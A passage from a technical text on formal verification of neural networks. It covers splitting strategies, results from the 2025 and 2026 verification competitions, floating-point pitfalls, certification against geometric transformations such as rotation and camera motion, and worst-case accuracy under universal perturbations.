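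One way to split is to fix the sign of a ReLU's input, which makes that ReLU linear. Take the margin from the previous section with its constant lowered by 0.5:

m = 1 + ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂.

The true minimum of m for inputs between −1 and 1 is 0.5, but the best bound from separate relaxations is −0.25. If we split on the sign of z₂, then m = 1 + ReLU(z₁) when z₂ ≤ 0, which is at least 1. When z₂ ≥ 0, the bound ReLU(z₁) ≥ 0.5z₁ gives m ≥ 1 − 0.5x₂, which is at least 0.5. One split therefore completes the proof and recovers the exact minimum.

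Splitting on z₁ is much less effective. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU becomes 2x₁ + x₂, and the upper line for the second gives

m ≥ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The minimum over the box is −2, which is worse than before the split. It occurs at (−1, −1), where z₁ is −3, so this input is outside the case z₁ ≥ 0. β-CROWN, the method that α,β-CROWN uses for such splits, adds this condition to the bound by subtracting βz₁ for some β ≥ 0. With β = 0.75, the right-hand side becomes −0.25x₂, and the bound rises to −0.25. The case z₁ ≤ 0 also gives −0.25, so the split still hasn't improved the bound.

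Splitting does help once the verifier recomputes the hidden ranges for each case. When z₁ ≥ 0, the lower limit of z₂ rises from −2 to −0.5. This lowers the upper line for the second ReLU, and the bound becomes 0.2. The other case gives 0.5, so the property holds. In 2025, the developers of α,β-CROWN added a procedure of this type, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that need no further checking and tightens the hidden ranges. They report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it cut running time by over 50% on one family of control problems.

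A finished case can also help with the others. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. No counterexample can have that combination, so a cutting plane can exclude it from the remaining cases. BICCOS, another part of α,β-CROWN, derives cutting planes from the search this way.

Splitting on every unstable neuron leaves only linear programs, so the method is complete, but the worst case is intractable with thousands of unstable neurons. In practice, the bounds must be tight enough to resolve most cases long before the sign of every unstable neuron's input is fixed.

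### Splitting the input

The other way is to divide the input set itself. How well this works depends on the number of free parameters. Dividing the range of each of three parameters into ten pieces gives 1,000 cases to check. Halving the interval of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cases, or about 10²³⁶.

A verifier can halve the intervals of only a few pixels, but this tightens the bounds very little. For a neuron that weights all 784 pixels equally, halving one pixel's interval narrows the neuron's range by less than 0.1%. If a single brightness shift s moves all the pixels, halving the range of s halves the range of every neuron in the first hidden layer. Splitting therefore works better for correlated perturbations with few parameters, because it creates fewer pieces and each split has a larger effect.

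The overestimation shrinks at different rates for different methods. With IBP, it is roughly proportional to the width of the piece. If a network computes 2s − s, IBP returns a range three times as wide as the true one. For s in [−1, 1], the excess width is 4, and for a piece one tenth as wide, it is 0.4. Every piece has this error, whether or not the input to a ReLU changes sign in it.

Linear bounds are exact on any piece where no ReLU's input changes sign. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], the largest gap between the function and its upper line is −ul/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the width of the range. The gap is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1], but if we cut that range into ten equal pieces, at most one piece contains the bend in its interior, and the gap there is at most 0.05. If the input depends on a single parameter and the ReLUs change sign at k values of it, the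 bounds have errors in at most k pieces, however many pieces we use.

For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, a straight line between two points on the curve differs from it by at most Mw²/8, where w is the width of the piece and M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. Making the pieces one tenth as wide reduces this error by a factor of 100. Suppose a bound over the whole input set is below the true minimum by nine times the margin. Each parameter then needs ten pieces if the error shrinks in proportion to the width, but only four if it shrinks with the square of the width. For three parameters, that means 1,000 cases or 64, respectively.

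Verifiers choose between the two kinds of splitting accordingly. According to the developers' descriptions reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA splits both at the same time. Both verifiers are based on zonotopes. The aircraft collision networks that Katz and colleagues studied have only five inputs. In early work on them, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems from this family with a limit of 116 seconds each, though on much faster hardware.

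### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

The organisers of this annual competition run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool solves an instance if it proves the property or produces a valid counterexample within the time limit. It receives 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The table shows the share of instances solved in the regular track, which consists of benchmarks chosen by at least half of the participants.

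| Tool | Main methods | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, cutting planes, branch and bound | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, branch and bound | did not enter | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning from logic solvers, with bounds on the network | 90.3% | 78.2% |
| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 69.4% | 52.7% |
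| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting | did not enter | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN won both years. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, came from two people at Stony Brook University who had an AI coding assistant write the program over two months.

The figure for α,β-CROWN was lower in 2026 because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and the additions were harder. Its share rose from 95.4% to 96.5% on the 16 benchmark families that appeared in both years, but was 83% on the eight additions. These shares also depend heavily on one sentence-classification benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of its instances, out of 3,373 in total in 2026, and without them the overall share would have been 91%. The winning team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

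Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple is a baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. On the collision networks it proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. On a benchmark of malware classifiers they proved 120 and 121, so splitting made almost no difference. The overall comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the instances that CROWN could prove on its own and because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

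Complete verification still isn't easy, despite the high scores. One new benchmark used image classifiers trained to be certifiable. Before the competition, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for these networks, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. It left 5% undecided overall and 14% for one wide CIFAR-10 network. He then picked 60 instances, favoring harder ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

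Most benchmarks use boxes, but in some the inputs to the classifier or controller vary together:

- **Sheared digits.** A generative network distorts a fixed MNIST digit according to a few latent numbers, and a classifier reads the result. The verifier analyses the two networks as one, with the latent numbers confined to a ball. The distorted images form a curved set in pixel space. Six tools solved all 72 instances in 2026. Their proofs cover only the distortions that the generative network can produce, which may not match those in the real world.
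- **Stability of a flying robot.** The property concerns a function V, itself computed by a network, that must behave like an energy and decrease as the robot moves. The input set is a ring of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂ in six dimensions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and the next best tool solved nine.
- **Images made from a few numbers.** One benchmark feeds a distance and four noise variables to an image generator and checks whether a second network recovers the distance. There are only five free inputs, however many pixels the image has. The two leading tools solved 20 of 21 instances.

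A benchmark on camera motion instead turns a one-parameter set back into a box. It projects a room for camera movements within some range and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

Boxes were used partly because the old file format could express neither linear constraints between inputs nor properties that involve several runs of one network. The version introduced in 2026 can express both, and every benchmark in the regular track was available in it.

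### Which proofs can one trust?

For most instances nobody knows the answer in advance, so the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2025 NNV, a tool that computes output sets, claimed proofs for 190 of 200 robustness problems on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 29 of the same 200. The two tools must therefore contradict each other on at least 19 problems, yet NNV received full marks for the benchmark and no penalty. When the organisers rescored the track with a small numerical tolerance, they counted 19 incorrect results for NNV.

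Something similar may have happened in 2026 with a benchmark of small vision transformers. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed inputs for which attacks succeeded, so false proofs would be hard to expose. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score on this one.

Synthetic benchmarks with known answers or hidden counterexamples are a better test of soundness. One is built from 3SAT problems similar to those in the hardness proof and contains 50 true and 50 false properties. In 2026, SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect answers on it, and even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on another soundness benchmark.

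Like bugs, rounding can cause problems. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues noticed that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another because the two rounded differently, which is also why they scored the results twice. For 2026 Ladner and colleagues required the input of a counterexample to satisfy its constraints exactly, since any tolerance there would enlarge the input set and could turn a true property into a false one. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

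### Rounding in the deployed network

Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that such differences can be far larger than a borderline rounding error if someone designs the network to exploit them. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ because the format has no room for the last digit. Suppose a neuron adds up 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. In that order, the result is 512. If the neuron starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones, each one is lost, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0.

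Interval arithmetic with careful rounding does not catch this. If the verifier also adds from left to right, every step is exact and its interval is [512, 512]. That interval contains the exact result but not the 0 that a deployed network might compute. An attacker can use the neuron as a switch that changes the network's decisions whenever the result is 0. Another switch relies on precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

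Szász and colleagues built such switches into an MNIST classifier. Its accuracy was 98.11% normally and 0.11% when a switch was triggered. In one case, accuracy was 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten. The researchers tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, and all ten missed both the precision switch and the switch with 512 ones. DeepZ caught an easier switch, but its allowance for the order of addition evidently doesn't cover every order.

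These experiments give little evidence about how often an honestly trained network would fail. The attacker must be able to alter the weights, and none of the eight software and hardware combinations tested triggered the switch with 512 ones. Without such tampering, rounding should mainly matter for inputs whose margin is very close to zero, as in the competition.

Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which a remedy is possible, though they do not offer a finished one. If the deployed network always performs its operations in the same known order, with known precision and rounding, interval arithmetic that follows this order exactly is sound. This approach requires a separate proof for each environment and rules out hardware that changes the order from run to run. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places, is another option because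 its rounding error has a known limit.

When the order is unknown, they suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard. A verifier can avoid that search by using a standard bound from numerical analysis. For any order of adding n numbers with rounding to nearest, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|,

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the neuron with 512 ones, this gives an error of up to about 1,026, so the widened interval includes 0 and the verifier would not overlook the switch. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs in single precision, the allowance is about 0.02% of the sum of the absolute terms. That is small for one neuron, but it grows as later layers amplify it, and it is valid only if the deployed network really uses the stated precision throughout.

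## Image transformations governed by a few parameters

Haze, blur or a small rotation can alter every pixel of a photograph, but a few parameters can describe each change. If a verifier works with these parameters, it can preserve the correlations between pixels, and splitting the parameter ranges into smaller pieces becomes practical. The verifier must then know how each pixel depends on the parameters. For some transformations, a layer added to the network can express this dependence exactly. For transformations that move the contents of the image, such as rotation, the verifier has to use bounds on the dependence.

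### Transformations that are linear in their parameters

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model a uniform haze of colour C as

x′ᵢ = (1 − ε)xᵢ + εC = xᵢ + ε(C − xᵢ),

where ε runs from 0 for a clear image to 1 for nothing but haze. For a given photograph, xᵢ and C are constants. A layer with the single input ε, weights C − xᵢ and biases xᵢ therefore produces the hazy image exactly, and it can go in front of the classifier like the earlier layer for brightness. Mohapatra and colleagues built their general framework on such additions, which they call semantic perturbation layers in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019).

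Paterson and colleagues used a complete verifier to find how much haze two small classifiers of speed-limit signs could withstand, and compared this with the largest box each could withstand. On one image, the first network withstood haze up to 0.623 and a box with ε = 0.002. The second withstood less haze, 0.525, but a larger box, 0.006. The published box limits take only three values, so they give only a rough ranking of the networks. If a pixel differs from the haze colour by 0.5, haze of 0.623 changes it by about 0.31, more than 100 times the first network's box limit. Testing single haze levels gave the same limits as the verifier on all 30 images, but only the verifier rules out a failure at some lower level.

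Some transformations become linear after a change of parameter. Paterson and colleagues' formula for contrast is (xᵢ − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), with results below 0 or above 1 clipped to that range. If we set g = 1/(1 − ε), the formula becomes

0.5 + g(xᵢ − 0.5),

which is linear in g. Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 corresponds to raising g from 1 to 2. For the clipping, we can add two ReLUs per pixel, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest. This description is exact, although a verifier may lose some precision at those ReLUs if they are unstable.

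Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the grid of weights is called a kernel. For a fixed image, the result is linear in the weights. Mixing the original image x with a fully blurred version x̄ in proportion t gives x + t(x̄ − x), which again needs only a layer with one input, t.

A Gaussian kernel is harder because its weights depend nonlinearly on its standard deviation σ. For a single row of pixels, a symmetric kernel three pixels wide has weight w on each neighbour and 1 − 2w in the centre, so w can replace σ as the parameter. A kernel five pixels wide has two free weights, and changing σ moves them along a curve. We could make both weights inputs and bound the curve with a box, but the box would also contain kernels that no σ produces.

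If the only parameter of a blur is a whole-number kernel size, one can test every size and does not need bounds. For an image 32 pixels wide, the sizes run from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32, which gives 31 blurred images to test. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) verifies classifiers by this kind of enumeration.

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) applied a one-input layer to an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems. One of the detector's networks takes two 25 × 25-pixel infrared images of the same spot and scores whether a fire has appeared in the later one. The researchers add a fire pattern to the later image and multiply its brightness by a factor s between 1 and 2. The score should never fall below its value at s = 1.

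The verifier α,β-CROWN settled each of the 2,011 cases within five minutes. It proved the property in 56% and found a counterexample in the other 44%. Because the added layer is exact, these counterexamples are images that the simulation of a brighter fire produces. Refaeli and colleagues call the property monotonicity, but they check a weaker condition. For example, a score that starts at 0.6, rises to 0.9 at s = 1.5 and drops to 0.7 at s = 2 would pass.

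### Rotation, scaling and shear

When a program turns a pixel's position back to rotate an image, it usually lands between four original pixels, and bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them. If the point lies a fraction a of the way across the square between them and a fraction b of the way up, the new value is

(1 − a)(1 − b)p₀₀ + a(1 − b)p₁₀ + (1 − a)b·p₀₁ + ab·p₁₁,

where the p's are the four original values. Scaling and shearing use the same formula with a different rule for the position.

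The result is nonlinear in the angle because a and b depend on the angle's sine and cosine, and the formula multiplies a by b. It also has kinks because the four pixels change whenever the point crosses into another square.

All these steps can still be written as layers and bounds propagated through them, but *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) observes that this often gives loose or uninformative bounds. For example, if a pixel at (5, 1), measured from the centre of the image, is rotated by up to 45°, its possible positions form an arc from (5, 1) to about (2.8, 4.2). Separate intervals for the two coordinates allow every point in the surrounding rectangle, including the corner (5, 4.2), which is 6.6 from the centre, while every point on the arc is 5.1 from it. The interval for the pixel's value must therefore account for parts of the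 image that the rotation never brings to that pixel.

### Fitting and correcting linear bounds

DeepG, introduced by Balunović, Baader and colleagues in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), avoids this build-up of error by bounding the whole transformation at once. It divides the parameter range into pieces. For each piece and each pixel, it looks for one linear function of the parameters that stays below the pixel's value and one that stays above it, with the smallest average gap.

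To find the lower function, DeepG draws random parameter values and computes the pixel's true value at each. A linear program then finds the line that lies below all the samples and is closest to them on average. The paper's running example is the pixel at (5, 1) in an image of an MNIST digit. At angles φ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, its values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line is 1.07 − 0.9φ, which touches the first and last samples. It isn't yet a sound bound, because it gives 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel value exceeds 1.

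DeepG then bounds the greatest violation, the largest amount by which the line rises above the true value. If the violation changes at a rate of at most G on an interval of width h, it cannot exceed its value at the midpoint plus Gh/2. DeepG computes this upper limit for each interval and keeps dividing the interval with the highest limit. It stops when no limit exceeds the largest violation found so far by more than a chosen tolerance. This technique is called Lipschitz optimisation, after the name for functions with a bounded rate of change.

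DeepG computes G by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of the pixel's value. G may be far too large, but it is multiplied by h, which shrinks with further splitting, so we can make the error as small as we like.

In the example, the search has a tolerance of 0.02 and finds a violation of 0.08. DeepG lowers the line by their sum, 0.10, which gives the sound lower bound 0.97 − 0.9φ. It computes the upper bound the same way, with the directions reversed. Balunović and colleagues prove that, given enough samples, the average gap very likely exceeds the smallest possible gap by no more than about the tolerance.

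The lines preserve much of the dependence between pixels, because changes that two pixels share cancel when one pixel's value is subtracted from the other's, as they do with shared noise symbols.

Balunović and colleagues gave both kinds of bounds to the same verifier, DeepPoly, with the same pieces and about the same computation time. The table shows six of their ten tests. The percentages are of images that the network classified correctly without transformation. An attack consisted of trying 100 random transformations.

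| Images | Transformation | Attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Translation ±2 pixels in both directions | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
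| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |

For the CIFAR-10 rotations, 98.6% of the images have either a proof of robustness or a successful attack. However, the network classified only 71.2% of unrotated images correctly, so its certified accuracy is roughly 63%. With four parameters on MNIST, 66% of the images have neither a proof nor a successful attack. Intervals certified at most 3.5% of images in any test with more than one parameter.

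Balunović and colleagues also tried tracking linear dependence through each operation separately. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, this method certified 14% of images, compared with none for intervals and 90% for DeepG. Most of DeepG's improvement over intervals therefore came from fitting the bounds to the whole transformation.

The correction matters more than the number of samples. For small rotations combined with scaling, the method certified 54.8% of the images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raised this to 96.5% and added only a tenth of a second. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, the rate was 98.2%, but computing the bounds took 46 seconds instead of about one.

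The method also works on larger networks. On one with 312,000 neurons, DeepG's bounds certified 91.1% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 2°, whereas interval bounds certified 1.3%. Computing the bounds took about 25 seconds, and DeepPoly then took almost nine minutes per image.

### Several lines per pixel

A single line fits a sharply bent curve poorly, so Batten, Zheng and colleagues (*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, 2024) bound the curve with several lines on each side. The lower bound is the highest of the lower lines at each point, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. They divide the parameter range into sections and fit one line to the samples in each, but each line must bound the samples from the whole range. As in DeepG, they then use Lipschitz optimisation to find how far to shift the bounds.

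Suppose a pixel's value is |θ| for θ between −1 and 1. The best single lower line is 0 and the best upper line is 1, and they enclose an area of 2. With two lower lines, θ and −θ, the lower bound is exact and the area falls to 1. More upper lines don't help, because the lines always enclose a convex set. That set contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1), so it must also contain (0, 1), although the pixel's true value at θ = 0 is 0.

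Splitting the range at zero would make the description exact, since |θ| is a straight line on each half. But splitting requires a separate verifier run for each piece, while using the extra lines requires only one run. Batten and colleagues used Venus, a verifier that accepts these extra constraints and represents the state of each unstable ReLU with a binary variable.

On a small convolutional network for MNIST, with one run per image and no splitting, two lines certified many more of the 50 test images than one line:

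| Transformation | One line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, parameter 10 | 20% | 48% |
| Shear, parameter 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling, parameter 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Translation, parameter 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

The average verification time also fell in all four tests, since tighter bounds let Venus finish more proofs.

The cause of the gain over the published DeepG results is harder to identify. For CIFAR-10 images with rotation and shear, the rate rose from 54.2% to 66.0%. Batten and colleagues reached 65.0% with single lines by combining them with Venus and the limits on valid pixel values, so the second line added only one percentage point. That test split the parameter range into four pieces, on which the pixel curves are nearly straight. On MNIST, the rates were 87.8% for DeepG, 90.8% for single lines with Venus and 92.9% for two lines. The DeepG rate may not be directly comparable,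 because Batten and colleagues describe a rotation of 30° in ten pieces of 3°, whereas DeepG covered angles from −30° to 30°.

Their counterexamples may also be spurious. In the shear test on a small fully connected network, Venus settled every image. It gave proofs for 20% and counterexamples for 80% with single lines, and 26% and 74% with two lines. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least three have a proof with two lines but a counterexample with single lines. The proofs are sound, so those counterexamples must be images in the looser enclosure that no shear produces. One should therefore run the real transformation before treating such a counterexample as an error of the network.

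Cohen and colleagues keep one line on each side but improve the fitting and the Lipschitz optimisation. They also run the method on graphics processors. They report tighter bounds and shorter running times than earlier work.

### Camera motion

Rotating a flat image mimics rolling the camera around its line of sight. If the camera turns sideways or moves, perspective also changes the image. The mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway, is called a homography. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extend the method with several lines to these camera motions in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*.

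In a homography, the position in the original image is a quotient of two expressions in the camera's motion. For a sideways turn by ψ, called yaw, the horizontal position simplifies to

u₀ = x_c + f·tan(ψ + β), with β = arctan((u − x_c)/f),

where u is the pixel's column in the new image, x_c is the central column and f is the focal length in pixels. This position moves at a rate of f/cos²(ψ + β), which is larger towards the edge of the image. The rate has no limit as ψ + β approaches 90°, so Lipschitz optimisation would fail there. The critical angles in the experiments were at least 72°, and the perturbations were far smaller. Within the permitted range, the rate is highest at one of the ends, which gives the bound that the optimisation needs.

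The formula for yaw holds for any scene, because turning a camera about its own centre doesn't reveal anything hidden behind other objects. When the camera changes position, the method assumes the camera is viewing a flat surface with nothing in front of it.

Durand and colleagues report that their program takes up to 89% less time to compute the pixel bounds, which makes it up to about nine times as fast, and produces 7% tighter bounds. Both figures compare it with their own reimplementation of Batten and colleagues' method on ordinary flat rotations, since the older method can't handle perspective.

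| Images | Rotation | Older method | New method | Reduction in enclosed area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5° | 87.6 s | 7.0 s | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5° | 910.3 s | 98.7 s | 1.0% |
| MNIST | 20° | 90.3 s | 36.2 s | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20° | 891.0 s | 530.9 s | 7.3% |

The largest speed-ups and the tighter bounds occur in different tests. For CIFAR-10 at 20°, where the bounds improved most, the time fell by only 40%. Much of the speed comes from processing pixels in parallel and splitting the range from the start, so the search takes fewer steps.

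With the new bounds, Durand and colleagues certified 76% of MNIST images for yaw of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. They did not split the yaw range, so some of this decline comes from looser bounds and not from the network. For networks that classify traffic signs, they certified no images under any of six camera motions and concluded that these networks lack robustness. But 178 of the roughly 600 attempts ran out of time, and the remaining failures could include counterexamples that no camera motion produces. For a classifier that checks whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1°.

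The share of images that can be certified also depends on what fills the part of the new view that lies outside the original photograph. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, 34% of images were certified with a black fill and 42% with a mirror image of the edge. A real camera would capture more of the scene there, which neither fill reproduces.

### Many pieces proved, few images certified

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, tested rotations of up to 40° in either direction on 100 MNIST images. They divided the range into 200 pieces of 0.4° and tried to verify each with DeepZ. They verified 82.1% of the pieces but certified only 15% of the images over the full range.

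The two figures differ because an image counts as certified only if all 200 of its pieces have a proof, so a single failure, for example between 39.6° and 40°, loses the certificate for the whole range. If each piece had an independent 82.1% chance of success, all 200 would succeed with probability 0.821²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷. The observed 15% is far higher because success depends on the image, and neighbouring angles give similar pictures.

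The fully certified images account for 15 of the 82.1 percentage points. The other 85 images account for the remaining 67.1, so on average 79% of their pieces have proofs. The average uncertified image therefore lacks proofs for about 42 pieces, which together cover 17° of the 80° range.

Some of these failures are probably real errors. The network was trained to withstand small altered patches but not rotations, so it may well misread a digit turned by 40°. Other failures may come from loose bounds. Fischer and colleagues don't report how many unproved pieces contain a misclassified image, so one can't tell the two causes apart.

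Finer splitting can remove only the failures that come from loose bounds. In a second test with rotations of up to 2° and small changes in contrast and brightness, Fischer and colleagues increased the number of pieces:

| Pieces | Pieces proved | Images certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.3% | 73% | 3.1 s |
| 6 | 94.8% | 91% | 9.3 s |
| 8 | 95.9% | 93% | 20.6 s |
| 10 | 96.5% | 95% | 38.5 s |

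Increasing the number of pieces from four to six certified another 18 images, but increasing it from eight to ten certified only two more. With ten pieces, the five uncertified images have proofs for only 30% of their pieces on average, so the failures are not confined to a few angles.

The 15% figure is the right one for a guarantee that no rotation within 40° changes the decision. If the angle is instead drawn uniformly at random from that range, the decision on these images is correct at least 82.1% of the time.

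Fischer and colleagues also found a way to reuse proofs across pieces. They prove that the network decides correctly for every set of neuron values in a box at a hidden layer. If the bounds for a new piece fall inside that box, the verifier can stop there. For the rotations of up to 40°, three such boxes covered 58.5% of the pieces, and the running time fell from 11.8 to 8.3 seconds. This makes verification faster but does not certify any more images.

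### A learned model of blur

Some disturbances can't be described by a simple formula. For example, a distant fire fills less than one pixel of an infrared image, but the detector's optics spread its light over a patch of about 5 × 5 pixels. The spread depends on the fire's exact position (x, y) within the pixel and on a blur parameter σ that varies between sensors. The manufacturer supplies a nonlinear simulation that computes the patch, but standard verifiers can't process it.

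Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a small network to imitate the simulation. Its four inputs are x, y, σ and the fire's intensity, and its 25 outputs are the pixel values of the patch. A fixed layer adds the patch to a background image, and the detector computes a score for the combined image. The verifier treats the small network, the fixed layer and the detector as one network, and tries to prove that the score stays above the alarm threshold for every permitted combination of the four inputs.

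This was much harder than the test with a single brightness parameter. With a graphics processor and four hours per case, α,β-CROWN produced these results:

| Result | Cases | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27% | 8,014 s |
| Counterexample | 212 | 11% | 44 s |
| Undecided after four hours | 1,251 | 62% | |

The paper gives an overall average of 2,188 seconds, but this figure requires counting the undecided cases as zero. Counting them as four hours each gives about 11,100 seconds, or a little over three hours. The experiment's description mentions 1,698 cases, but the results add up to 2,011. The added network has only four inputs, but the verifier must also bound its 256 hidden neurons before it reaches the detector.

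The 548 proofs hold for patches from the learned network, which may differ from those of the simulation. Refaeli and colleagues measured the difference on examples that they had not used for training, found it smaller than the sensor's noise, and concluded that it is negligible. This isn't enough for a certificate, because the error could be larger at some combination that they didn't test. The proofs also cover only a fixed background image with no additional noise, so they don't show that an error smaller than the sensor's noise would leave the decision unchanged.

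Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, because we can run the manufacturer's simulation on the four input values and see whether the detector misses the fire. To check a proof, we need a bound on the error for every permitted input. If we knew that each of the 25 pixels differs from its simulated value by at most η, we could add an independent error between −η and η to each pixel and repeat the verification. The result would then hold for the simulation too, but the verification would have 25 more free inputs and give a somewhat looser bound.

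Lipschitz optimisation could supply η, just as DeepG uses it to bound the greatest violation of a line. Taking 50 steps for each of the four inputs would mean comparing the network with the simulation at 6.25 million points, which is feasible for such a small network if the simulation is fast. The method would also need a limit on how quickly the simulation's output can change between those points, which Refaeli and colleagues don't give. They list verification of the blur network as future work.

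## One perturbation applied to many inputs

The shared parameters in the previous section link the pixels of a single image. A universal perturbation, such as a sticker on a camera lens, also links different images, because the attacker must choose one pattern before knowing what the camera will see. A verifier that uses this restriction can prove stronger guarantees than a verifier that lets the attacker choose a new pattern for each image.

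### Worst-case accuracy

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) considers two ways such patterns arise. In a universal adversarial attack, an attacker computes a pattern that makes a trained network misclassify most images. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the network learns to assign a chosen class to images containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In both cases, the question is how many images the network still classifies correctly under the worst pattern.

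For n images x₁, …, xₙ and a pattern d whose entries lie between −ε and ε, the worst-case accuracy is

min over d of (1/n) · (number of images i for which every margin at xᵢ + d is positive).

The attacker picks one perturbation d and applies it to every image, and the worst-case accuracy is the fraction of images still classified correctly under the most damaging d. Certifying the images separately counts only those whose margins stay positive for every d. This gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case accuracy, but the bound can be far too low because different images may fail under different d.

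In the example from the opening section, image A has the margin 0.5 + d and image B has the margin 0.5 − d, with d between −1 and 1. Each image fails for some values of d, so certifying them separately gives an accuracy of 0, even with a complete verifier. But they never fail for the same d, so at least one is always classified correctly and the worst-case accuracy is 1/2. This guarantee holds for the pair without certifying either image, since which one can fail depends on d.

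The gain depends on whether the images are vulnerable to different patterns. If B also had the margin 0.5 + d, the pattern d = −1 would make both margins negative, and restricting the perturbation to one pattern would not help.

### Counting failures with an integer program

Zeng and colleagues start with linear bounds from back-substitution, but they treat the pattern d as the input variable and each image as a constant. For image i and rival class k, this gives

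margin ≥ aᵢₖ·d + bᵢₖ.

Instead of concretising each bound on its own, they keep the bounds as functions of d and search for the single d at which the bounds fail for the most images. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A slightly simpler program than the published one, with the same solution, is to minimise Σqᵢ subject to

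aᵢₖ·d + bᵢₖ ≤ M(1 − sᵢₖ) and qᵢ ≥ 1 − Σₖ sᵢₖ,

where every qᵢ and sᵢₖ is 0 or 1 and M is larger than any value the bounds can take. The solver may set sᵢₖ to 1 only if the bound for rival k is zero or negative. Image i then counts as a failure and qᵢ can be 0. If sᵢₖ is 0, the large M makes the constraint on d irrelevant.

Suppose three images have the bounds 0.4 + d₁, 0.4 + d₂ and 0.4 − d₁ − d₂, with d₁ and d₂ between −1 and 1. The patterns (−1, −1) and (−0.5, 1) each make two of the bounds negative. For all three to be zero or less, d₁ and d₂ would both have to be at most −0.4 while their sum was at least 0.4, which is impossible. The program therefore returns 1/3, whereas separate certification gives 0.

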